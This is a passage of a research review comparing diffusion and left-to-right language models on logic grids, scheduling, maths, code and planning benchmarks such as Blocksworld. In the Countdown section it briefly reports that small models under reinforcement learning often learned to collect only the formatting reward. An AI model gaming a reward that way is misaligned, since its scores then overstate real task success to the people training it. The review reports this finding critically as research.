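| State of the grid | Highest probability in each blank cell | Mean confidence |
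|---|---|---|
| Three blanks | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 |
| After a correct entry in one of them | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.94 |
| After a wrong entry instead | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 |

A wrong entry can lower the model's confidence about a blank cell by leaving it with no candidate that satisfies every rule. No candidate clearly fits best, so the model spreads its probability among several. A left-to-right model predicts only the next cell, so a single pass doesn't give its confidence about all the blank cells.

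Jeon and colleagues support the idea with a simplified model, in which a grid that breaks V rules has a probability proportional to exp(−βV). A larger β favours correct grids more strongly. If the network's probabilities match this model exactly, then

(average V over all completions) − (V of the best completion) ≤ |M| × ψ(C) / β

where ψ(C) = −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) + (1 − C) log(k − 1), and k is the number of possible values per cell. The function ψ falls as confidence rises. With three blanks, four values per cell and β = 2, the bound is 1.67 broken rules at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.38 at 0.95.

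This doesn't prove that a confident model can still solve the puzzle, because the best remaining completion may break rules. If only perfect grids count, β is infinite and the bound is zero at every level of confidence. The network's probabilities are also only estimates, and its training examples were all partial copies of correct answers, so training didn't teach it how confident to be about a grid that already contains a mistake.

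Experiments provide better evidence. When ZebraLogic-Hard grids were half full, the model's mean confidence averaged 0.975 in puzzles it went on to solve and 0.835 in those it got wrong. Larger puzzles are harder and the model is less certain about them, which could produce such a gap by itself. But the gap appeared at every grid size, although it shrank from 0.118 in grids of 8 cells to 0.061 in grids of 36. Confidence distinguished good job-shop schedules from bad ones much less clearly.

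### Fill, check, search, undo

For logic puzzles, the procedure works as follows:

1. Fill the whole grid once, one cell per forward pass, using confidence-based decoding. Jeon and colleagues call this greedy decoding.
2. Check mean confidence over the last fifth of that attempt. If it never fell below 1.0, keep the answer. Otherwise, start again from an empty grid.
3. Whenever mean confidence is below 0.9, search. Try the five likeliest values in each blank cell, continue each trial for three steps, and choose the branch with the highest mean confidence.
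4. Whenever mean confidence is 0.9 or higher, fill one cell. If that lowers mean confidence, undo it and search instead.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the grid is full. Rosters use the same procedure with a different test in step 2. For job-shop schedules, the model does not search or undo anything. If confidence was low in the first attempt, the model writes ten more schedules at random, and a simple program picks the valid one that finishes soonest.

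Step 4 is called backtracking, but it can remove only the entry the model has just made. An older mistake stays in the grid, unless the model made it in the first attempt and step 2 discarded everything. A version that searched at regular intervals and never undid anything solved 90.2% of ZebraLogic-Hard, compared with 90.4% for the full procedure, a difference of one puzzle. Undoing entries mainly saves computation, since the version without it needed an average of 273 passes per puzzle and the full procedure needed 129.

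A short search can correct many failures because most of them depend on a few cells. Jeon and colleagues took 108 puzzles on which greedy decoding had failed and filled in 15% of the correct cells. The model then solved 87% of the puzzles.

The check in step 2 matters because the search can also spoil correct answers. When Jeon and colleagues ran the search on every logic puzzle, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 86.8%. On rosters it fell to 57.4%, well below the 73.0% for greedy decoding alone. With the check, the search ran on only 98 of the 500 rosters, where it corrected 19 and spoiled 2.

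### The results

Jeon and colleagues compared LLaDA-8B, Nie and colleagues' diffusion model, with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Meta's left-to-right model of the same size. They fine-tuned both on the same 30,000 examples of each task, and also tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of logic puzzles and rosters solved, and the percentage of schedules that were optimal.

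| Model and method | ZebraLogic-Hard | Nurse rostering | Job-shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, greedy | 34.6 | 13.8 | 45.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, best beam search | 35.0 | 14.8 | 71.2 |
| LLaDA-8B, greedy | 78.4 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, blackboard | 90.4 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.0 |

The two LLaDA rows use the same trained network, so the gains between them come entirely from the decoding procedure. On logic puzzles, the gain comes mostly from the largest puzzles, where greedy decoding was weakest and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 75.2%. The roster gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, given 19 corrections against 2 losses.

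The job-shop gain is weak evidence that revising a partial answer helps, because it comes from making more attempts and measuring each one, which a left-to-right model can also do. When LLaMA wrote ten schedules and kept the best, its score rose from 45.0% to 63.0%, and beam search raised it to 71.2%, slightly above LLaDA's greedy score. The two models were closer still on a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. LLaMA found the shortest tour 89.0% of the time when it kept the best of ten, compared with 92.7% for LLaDA with the blackboard method.

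### Judging one token at a time

Other researchers have taught diffusion models to judge individual tokens and remask the doubtful ones. PRISM, a method that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) present in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, adds a small output layer that estimates how likely each filled token is to be right, given all the others. To train it, they hide part of a correct text, let the model fill a blank, and record whether the result matches the original. With b = 1 for a match and b = 0 otherwise, the loss for a score g is

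L = −b log g − (1 − b) log(1 − g)

The score that minimizes PRISM's loss is provably a token's true probability given the other tokens, even if the model that filled the blanks is poor. During generation, each pass fills blanks and remasks the lowest-scoring tokens. On Sudoku, PRISM beat both ordinary masked diffusion and ReMDM, an earlier method that remasks tokens at random.

PRISM barely helped on ZebraLogic-Hard. Jeon and colleagues report 79.2% with it against 78.4% for greedy decoding, a difference of four puzzles. They trained the scores partly on the number of broken rules, so this is not an exact test of the original method, but the result fits Kim and colleagues' acknowledgement that scores for single tokens can't fully capture global errors. In the three-house puzzle, suppose the model has wrongly put both Arnold and water in house 3. If it hides "Arnold" to check that token, the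 water still in house 3 makes Arnold look right, and the same happens in reverse if it hides "water".

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models*, train the model to predict the blank marker wherever a token is wrong. The model then erases any token to which it gives a lower probability than the marker. A model that sees only the current grid can erase a mistake and then write it again, so Zhang and colleagues also feed it a condensed record of what each cell held at earlier steps. On solved Sudokus in which they had changed between 4 and 20 digits, a small model repaired 82.4% without this record and 93.4% with it. Repairing a board that is at least three-quarters correct is much easier than solving one, so these scores aren't comparable with those of the Sudoku solvers.

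### How fair is the comparison with LLaMA?

LLaDA gained most of its lead over LLaMA on logic puzzles without revising anything. It was 44 points ahead with greedy decoding, which never changes a filled cell, and the blackboard procedure added another 12. The 44-point lead must come from LLaDA's choice of order, its training or its lack of a causal mask. LLaMA filled every table in the same fixed order, and Jeon and colleagues didn't try training it on an easy-first order, which had worked well for Shah and colleagues on Sudoku.

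They did give LLaMA several chances to use more computation on ZebraLogic-Hard:

- Widening beam search from 8 candidates to 64 raised its score from 34.8% to 35.0%.
- Asking it to find its own mistakes and rewrite the table lowered its score from 34.6% to 26.2%.
- Having a program name the exact clues that the table violated, for up to three rounds, raised its score to 36.6%.

In the last test, the model couldn't repair the grid even when it was told which clues it had broken, but it had never been trained to correct a table. Its 30,000 training examples contained only puzzles and finished tables, and it had to write each replacement without working anything out first. Jeon and colleagues left out such practice to keep the training of the two models matched. The test therefore shows that feedback isn't enough for a model trained to answer immediately. A LLaMA trained on worked solutions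 or on corrections might do far better. Xu and colleagues found that kind of improvement on path-star graphs when they let models write out the backward trace.

The two models also used different amounts of computation. Greedy LLaDA needs 35 passes per logic puzzle on average, so the blackboard's 129 passes take nearly four times as much computation. LLaMA's greedy answer takes 80 passes, but each requires much less computation, because a left-to-right model stores its work on earlier tokens and processes only the new one. LLaDA reprocesses the puzzle and the whole grid on every pass. A single LLaDA pass probably takes about as much computation as LLaMA's entire greedy answer, in which case the blackboard uses more than ten times the computation of LLaMA's widest beam search. This difference doesn't explain LLaMA's low score, since LLaMA gained almost nothing from wider search.

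### What written reasoning adds

The tests of GPT-5.4 show how much a left-to-right model can gain from reasoning before it answers. Jeon and colleagues ran it in its standard mode, then with a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step, and then in its dedicated reasoning mode.

| GPT-5.4 | ZebraLogic-Hard | Nurse rostering | Job-shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.4 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
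| Told to reason step by step | 35.4 | 51.0 | 30.0 |
| Thinking | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.0 |

Reasoning added 49 to 70 points, several times what the blackboard added to LLaDA. But it is slow. GPT-5.4 Thinking took a median of 73 seconds and about 3,900 tokens per logic puzzle.

LLaDA's 17-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking on ZebraLogic-Hard is real, but it depends on task-specific fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, LLaDA solved four of the 500 puzzles and none of the rosters or schedules. After fine-tuning, it solved 13 more of the 400 job-shop problems than GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 3-point lead that is within the margin of error, and it was about 10 points behind on rosters.

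GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, rates GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 above GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published scores for these newer models on ZebraLogic-Hard.

Reasoning models score higher on the original ZebraLogic puzzles. Jeon and colleagues converted that benchmark to their one-token format, and the blackboard method solved 85.6%, up from 80.9% with greedy decoding. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 97.3% for the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, which shows that a model can solve these puzzles while writing from left to right. That model is far larger than LLaDA, so the comparison doesn't establish which approach is more efficient.

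Reasoning models need enough tokens to finish, however. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) limited models to 4,096 tokens on the same benchmark. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B solved 70.9% of the puzzles, but the version trained to reason at length solved only 35.5% and none of the larger ones. They suggest that long reasoning confuses the model, but a simpler explanation is that it ran out of tokens, since the o1 models had needed more than 5,000 on average.

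The same researchers also had language models translate the clues into a formal problem for a conventional solver, which did all the searching and backtracking. With Devstral Small 2, a left-to-right model of 24 billion parameters, this approach solved 97.9% of the benchmark. On their new set of larger puzzles, with up to eight houses and ten attributes, none of the small models they tested solved more than 1.25% alone, even with about 30,000 tokens to reason in. With the solver, the best of them solved 84.75%.

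## Mathematics and code: where free generation order helps and where it hurts

Filling the easiest cell first works well in Sudoku and logic grids, which have a single correct solution and can be filled in any order. But a mathematical solution or a computer program can be written correctly in many ways, and each line usually builds on the lines above it. To find out whether free order still helps with these tasks, researchers have tested diffusion models large enough to solve math and coding problems.

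### How good are large diffusion models?

LLaDA, Nie and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, did worse than Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces iLLaDA, a successor of the same size trained on 12 trillion tokens. After this general training, iLLaDA did slightly better on average than Qwen2.5 7B, but after further training to follow instructions, it was still behind Qwen's equivalent version. Diffusion models of this size have therefore roughly caught up with a left-to-right model from 2024.

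Building a diffusion model from a trained left-to-right model takes less training than starting from scratch. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5. Google fine-tuned its Gemma 4 model to make DiffusionGemma, which *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced in June. The conversion took less than 10% as many training tokens as the original model, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026). DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 20 tokens per forward pass, or roughly 1,500 per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. It can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality.

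Google's Gemini Diffusion and Inception's first Mercury model both date from 2025. Mercury 3 followed in October 2026 and is more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks while running 4 to 8 times faster. Luna and Haiku are the models OpenAI and Anthropic optimise for speed, not their strongest, and the comparison doesn't match the models by size.

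Mercury 3 is also built for speed, according to *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026). These models are fast because they write many tokens at once, so their success doesn't show that free order improves reasoning. The direct tests of generation order use LLaDA and Dream, whose weights are public.

### One attempt or many

A masked diffusion model can also write from left to right by always filling the leftmost blank. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this in *The Flexibility Trap* to compare left-to-right and free order within the same trained network. In their free-order mode, the model works through blocks of 32 tokens, with confidence-based decoding inside each block. This is a common way to run LLaDA, but even this "free" order moves broadly from left to right.

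The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs). Ni and colleagues scored them by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, they sampled n answers and counted the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over all its problems. The table gives LLaDA's scores in percent.

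| Benchmark | Free order, 1 attempt | Left to right, 1 attempt | Free order, 128 attempts | Left to right, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 34.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 34.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |

Free order did better on all four benchmarks with one attempt, but with 128 attempts left-to-right order did better on all four, by as much as 16 points. Free order also gained less from extra attempts in Dream and in LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA.

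Free order solved almost no problems that left-to-right order missed when Ni and colleagues gave LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model solved 21.3% of the problems (about 35) only in left-to-right order and 0.6% (one) only in free order. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, because each program has to pass a set of tests. They would be a bigger concern on GSM8K, where the answer is a single number.

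Ni and colleagues also varied the block size. Blocks of one token force the model to write from left to right, and larger blocks give it more freedom over the order. On HumanEval, pass@8, pass@32 and pass@128 all fell steadily as the blocks grew, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 32 tokens.

### Why postponing a word narrows the search

Partway through a solution, the next word could be "Since", "Therefore" or "But", and each would take the argument in a different direction. A left-to-right model has to pick one before continuing, and over many attempts it will try all three. Confidence-based decoding leaves the uncertain word blank and fills in easier text after it. By the time the model returns to the blank, the later text may have already settled the direction of the argument and left only one word that fits.

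Ni and colleagues found that LLaDA did skip such words on MATH-500. "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since" were among those it postponed most often. They then measured how uncertain the model was when it finally filled them in, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could go in the blank. Three equally likely words give an entropy of about 1.10, while one word at 98% and two at 1% give about 0.11. The connecting words had much lower entropy in free order than in left-to-right order, although the average entropy over all tokens was similar. Ni and colleagues call this "entropy degradation".

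If the problem is too little variety, more random sampling should help. Raising the temperature improved free order's results over many attempts, but its best setting still did worse than the best left-to-right setting. Ni and colleagues suggest that a high temperature also randomises tokens that have to be exact, such as program syntax. The margin rule, which had worked well on Sudoku, found more solutions over many attempts than standard confidence-based decoding, but it was slightly worse on the first attempt and still didn't match left-to-right order.

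Skipped connecting words are probably only part of the explanation, because mathematics and code seem to depend on reading order in other ways too. A model that fills blanks in random order has no tendency to leave the uncertain ones until last, yet it solved only 64.9% of HumanEval problems in 128 attempts, slightly fewer than with confidence-based decoding. Its first attempts succeeded only 12.4% of the time. It often had to write a token before any of the surrounding text existed, and some of its formulas were missing numbers.

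### Training from left to right, answering in free order

The number of problems a model can solve in many attempts matters for reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward r with the rest:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

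Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

GRPO uses the probability of the model's answer. For a left-to-right model, this is the product of the next-token probabilities. A diffusion model could have produced the same answer in any order, so the exact probability is a sum over every possible order, and even 10 tokens have 3.6 million orders. Earlier methods for diffusion models approximated this probability. In JustGRPO, Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by having the diffusion model write from left to right during reinforcement learning. For each token, the network's input is the earlier tokens with blanks everywhere else, which gives an exact probability.

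However, the network has no causal mask, so it needs a separate forward pass to score each token. JustGRPO still matched the best GSM8K accuracy of ESPO, one of the approximate methods, in a similar amount of training time and then continued to improve.

JustGRPO raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 78.6% to 89.1%. The same training in a fixed random order reached only 82.2%. Three methods that keep free order during training scored between 83.8% and 86.9% when Ni and colleagues reran them with settings matched to their own.

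The order discussed so far is the one used in training. To test the finished model, Ni and colleagues went back to confidence-based decoding in blocks of 32 tokens, so the 89.1% is a free-order score. It fits the earlier finding that free order is at least as good as left-to-right order when the model gets one attempt. The trained model also handled writing several tokens at once better than the original LLaDA did. On MBPP, its lead grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five.

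Free order can also work well in training if the model learns which position to fill. LLaDOU, a method that adds a small module to choose positions, solved 59.1% of HumanEval, compared with 49.4% for JustGRPO. On GSM8K the two scored about the same, with LLaDOU at 88.1%. The extra module and other differences in training make the comparison uneven, but the HumanEval result is evidence against a general rule that diffusion models should learn to reason from left to right.

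### When the answer has to come first

Some formats put the answer before the explanation. A business report may open with its conclusion, and a database may require a total before the figures that produce it. A left-to-right model writing directly in such a format must commit to an answer before writing any reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether diffusion models can avoid this. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, LLaDA and Dream to solve problems with the reasoning first and then with the answer first.

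The experiments used GSM8K, MATH-500 and a new benchmark of 1,000 problems called ReasonOrderQA. Each ReasonOrderQA problem has a few numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula. The formulas have four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W.

When the answer came first, Qwen lost up to 67% of its accuracy in relative terms, while Yu and colleagues put LLaDA's largest loss at 14%. Dream lost up to 46%, so diffusion alone doesn't prevent large losses. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited some of its dependence on order from the left-to-right model it came from.

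LLaDA handles this because confidence-based decoding can leave the answer blank while the model fills in the reasoning below it. The next table shows the step, out of 256, at which LLaDA finished writing the answer.

| Formula | Left to right | Surest token first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

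LLaDA delayed its answer longer on harder formulas, but delay doesn't help if the model can't solve the problem. On the hardest formula, LLaDA got only one of 109 answers right.

Yu and colleagues also changed the order in which LLaDA filled in the text. The table gives the percentage of ReasonOrderQA problems solved.

| Model and order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 29.4 |
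| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| LLaDA, top-probability | 69.0 | 57.3 |
| LLaDA, margin | 74.7 | 60.0 |

By these figures, LLaDA's relative loss with the usual top-probability rule was 17%, slightly more than the 14% maximum that Yu and colleagues give. Free order also explains only part of LLaDA's lead over Qwen when the answer comes first. The lead is 28 points with the top-probability rule and still 18 when LLaDA has to write from left to right. Those 18 points must come from other differences between the models, such as their training or LLaDA's lack of a causal mask.

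Qwen's score with the reasoning first is also far higher than any of LLaDA's. A left-to-right model can work out the problem in a separate draft and then print the answer first, so free order is most useful when the model cannot write such a draft.

### Where free order breaks down

LLaDA is less likely to answer too early when it is less confident about the answer than about the reasoning. For X + Y − Z, finding the three numbers and combining them are about equally difficult, so confidence is a poor guide to which should come first. LLaDA often answered too early, and its accuracy stayed at about 55% after step 20. For (X + Y) × Z, the arithmetic is clearly harder than finding the numbers. LLaDA found the numbers first, and its accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end.

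LLaDA fills in a fixed number of blanks, chosen in advance, and it performed worse when given more of them. With 64 blanks, it identified nearly all the hidden numbers within 11 steps at every difficulty level. With 256 blanks, this took between 20 and 87 steps, and its final answers were less accurate. This is a drawback because hard problems need more written reasoning, and therefore more blanks.

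The results on GSM8K support the same conclusion. When Yu and colleagues let LLaDA fill all 256 positions in any order, it solved about 55% of the problems, whether the answer came first or last. Ni and colleagues measured 78.6% for the same model when it generated blocks of 32 tokens from left to right. The two groups used different prompts, so the block size may not account for the whole gap, but a model with complete freedom over the order can evidently do much worse than one that moves broadly from left to right.

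In both groups' experiments, LLaDA postpones tokens it predicts with low confidence. This helps when the text that determines a token is still missing, as with an answer printed above its reasoning or a hard Sudoku cell whose neighbours are blank. It doesn't help with a word such as "Since" or "But", which is uncertain because the solution could go several ways. Filling in the later text first removes options the model could have explored.

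### Letting one kind of model plan for the other

Several groups have tried to combine the two kinds of generation. In the Stop-Think-AutoRegress model of Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, diffusion makes the plan and a left-to-right model writes the text. The model works in three stages:

1. It reads the prompt from left to right.
2. It stops and uses diffusion to turn random noise into a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the text to come. This takes about 50 steps.
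3. It writes the text from left to right, guided by those numbers.

In training, the model receives a noisy version of the numbers that represent the real continuation. It learns to remove the noise and use the numbers to write the continuation. The numbers therefore serve as a plan for the whole passage before the model chooses the first word.

Lovelace and colleagues built this model on GPT-2 Large and had it write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judge, preferred its endings to those of the larger GPT-2 XL more than 70% of the time for coherence and common sense. This is some evidence that planning ahead helps with stories, where Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training causes trouble. But the models were trained on different data, which could explain part of the preference, and a one-sentence ending requires little planning.

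In *Planner and Executor*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) had LLaDA plan the solution and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write the answer. When LLaDA wrote its plan in words, the pair solved 27.0% of DART-5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 36.5% for Llama alone. Berrayana and colleagues blamed the poor quality of LLaDA's text and trained a small network to pass LLaDA's internal state directly to Llama instead. The pair then solved 54.0%.

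That network had been trained on problems from the same collection and Llama had not, so the improvement doesn't come only from better planning. But the improvement carried over to AIME, a mathematics competition outside the network's training data, where the score rose from 3.5% for Llama by itself to as much as 14.0%.

The opposite arrangement, in which a left-to-right model writes a plan for a diffusion model, has worked well when the plan is in ordinary words. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem and added it to LLaDA's prompt, which raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 75.6% to 87.2%. St Sauver argues that diffusion models have trouble coordinating many positions at once and that a fixed plan gives them something to coordinate around. As evidence, St Sauver reports that the same plans helped the left-to-right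 LLaMA 3.1 8B only about half as much, raising its score from 82.0% to 87.7%.

The results on other tasks fit this explanation less well. On Countdown, the plans helped both models equally, and on small Sudokus they did little for LLaDA or made it worse. The planner's quality mattered a lot. Plans from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered LLaDA's score on GSM8K, and LLaDA's own plans made almost no difference. Much of the improvement must therefore come from Claude's better understanding of the problem. Some plans contained the answer, but St Sauver calculates that this accounts for at most 12% of the gain.

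*Planned Diffusion* (Israel, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both jobs. The model first writes a plan from left to right that divides its response into independent parts, then fills in all the parts at the same time by diffusion. The plan serves mainly to show which parts can safely be written in parallel. This method was 1.27 to 1.81 times as fast as ordinary left-to-right writing, but the model's win rate on a test of following instructions fell by 0.87% to 5.4%.

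## Planning tests for large reasoning models

Most of the left-to-right models that failed in the small experiments had to start answering immediately. Large commercial models now usually write out their reasoning first, and developers train them with reinforcement learning so that this reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Such reasoning greatly raised GPT-5.4's scores on logic grids, rosters and schedules. Tests built to measure planning show how much of the weakness remains.

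### Thinking in one order and answering in another

Ye and colleagues' left-to-right model failed on a Countdown problem with the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87. It started with 51 − 40 and ended with a false equation. With room for a chain of thought, a model could write something like this:

1. Try 51 − 40 = 11, which leaves 4, 11 and 16.
2. 16 × 4 = 64, and 64 + 11 = 75. That misses the target, so try something else.
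3. Work back from 87. It is 4 less than 91, and 40 + 51 = 91.
4. That leaves 16 and 4 to make the 4, and 16 ÷ 4 = 4.
5. Answer: 16 ÷ 4 = 4, 40 + 51 = 91, 91 − 4 = 87.

In step 2 the model rejects a branch, and although it can't erase the failed attempt, it can read it and avoid repeating it. In steps 3 and 4 it works out the last equation before the first, so step 5 only requires copying the answer. This makes the answer's first token easy to predict, when it was hard to predict from the question alone. Reversing the route did the same for path-star graphs, but here the model changes the order only in its draft, so the answer keeps its required format. Writing out steps also lets a network of fixed depth solve problems that it can't solve in one pass.

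Finished solutions are a poor source of such drafts because they leave out the dead ends. Gandhi and colleagues used search programs to supply the dead ends. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which contain the kinds of mistakes that are absent from training with teacher forcing.

### Countdown before and after reinforcement learning

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on Countdown problems with three or four numbers. A correct expression earned a reward of 0.9, and correct formatting earned 0.1. The models received no worked solutions or search traces. The table shows the average percentage of new problems that the largest model solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

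| Numbers in the problem | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 32 attempts | After, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 86 | 36 | 98 |
| 5 (not in training) | 0 | 46 | 8 | 75 |
| 6 (not in training) | 0 | 17 | 2 | 45 |

Before training, the models were close to guessing and tended to list expressions until they ran out of tokens. After training, even the smallest model solved 82% of four-number problems in a single attempt. These scores exclude unstable runs, and small models often learned to get only the formatting reward. The largest model's scores also come from just before its training reward began to fall. By the end of training, it solved 80% of four-number problems.

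The models did more than memorise solution types. Park and colleagues removed from training every problem whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C or a four-number extension of it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to produce these forms. It could already write them before training, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

Some solutions remained harder than others, such as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, where the model has to write "8 ÷" before the complicated part in parentheses that makes it a good start. Park and colleagues call such expressions right-heavy. For four-number expressions whose final operation is a division, the next table gives the percentage of answers of each shape that were correct.

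| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Left-heavy | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Right-heavy | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Park and colleagues describe this as a "lookahead bottleneck" that is fundamental for autoregressive models, but their evidence for that is thin. Only the smallest model shows a clear gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions. In the two larger models, the gap is at most three points, far less than the variation between training runs, and on subtraction the largest model did slightly better with right-heavy expressions.

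In their control experiment, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and the bottleneck did not appear. Those models also wrote from left to right, so the order of writing can't be the whole cause. Reinforcement learning may favour the easier shapes, because it strengthens whatever the model already gets right. Park and colleagues found signs of this in Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its fine-tuning data but only 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning.

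The choice of training problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single steps, each starting from a given state, with training on whole chains, in which the model must carry its own results forward. Training on single steps often improved those steps but did not reliably help with chains. Training on chains improved the chains and largely preserved or improved the single steps. Single-step training resembles teacher forcing in that the model is always given a correct starting state.

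### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Researchers in automated planning were testing language models before the path-star experiments. Their standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks. Suppose block C sits on A, B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting A on B first achieves half the goal, but A then has to come off before B can move onto C. The efficient plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

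*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a benchmark and found that even GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld tests. It also included Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but uses misleading names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and holding it becomes "pain". The names make no difference to a planning program, so a drop in a model's score shows how much it relies on familiar words. The names can also trigger safety filters. An appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) shows one stopping Gemini 1.5 Pro's reply to a disguised puzzle.

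*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks, and it solved 97.8% of them. It solved 52.8% of the disguised problems, compared with a few percent at best for earlier models. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had solved none. Its accuracy fell quickly on 110 harder problems, even though these were not disguised.

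The newest results come from much larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. The models could reason in writing but could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

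| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. When names were replaced with random strings, Gemini often still recognised familiar domains from their structure, so knowledge from training may have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in each of those it solved at most four fewer tasks than with the original names.

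Corrêa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.1 because of its training for reasoning. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

These tests accept any valid plan, however long, which can remove much of the need for lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This wastes moves but requires almost no search. A similar strategy might also explain an older finding that o1-preview's reasoning didn't get longer on Blocksworld problems where a search program would have to examine more positions.

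The advantage also varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes through a warehouse and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible, Gemini solved only 15 tasks, against 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Conventional planners also keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan.

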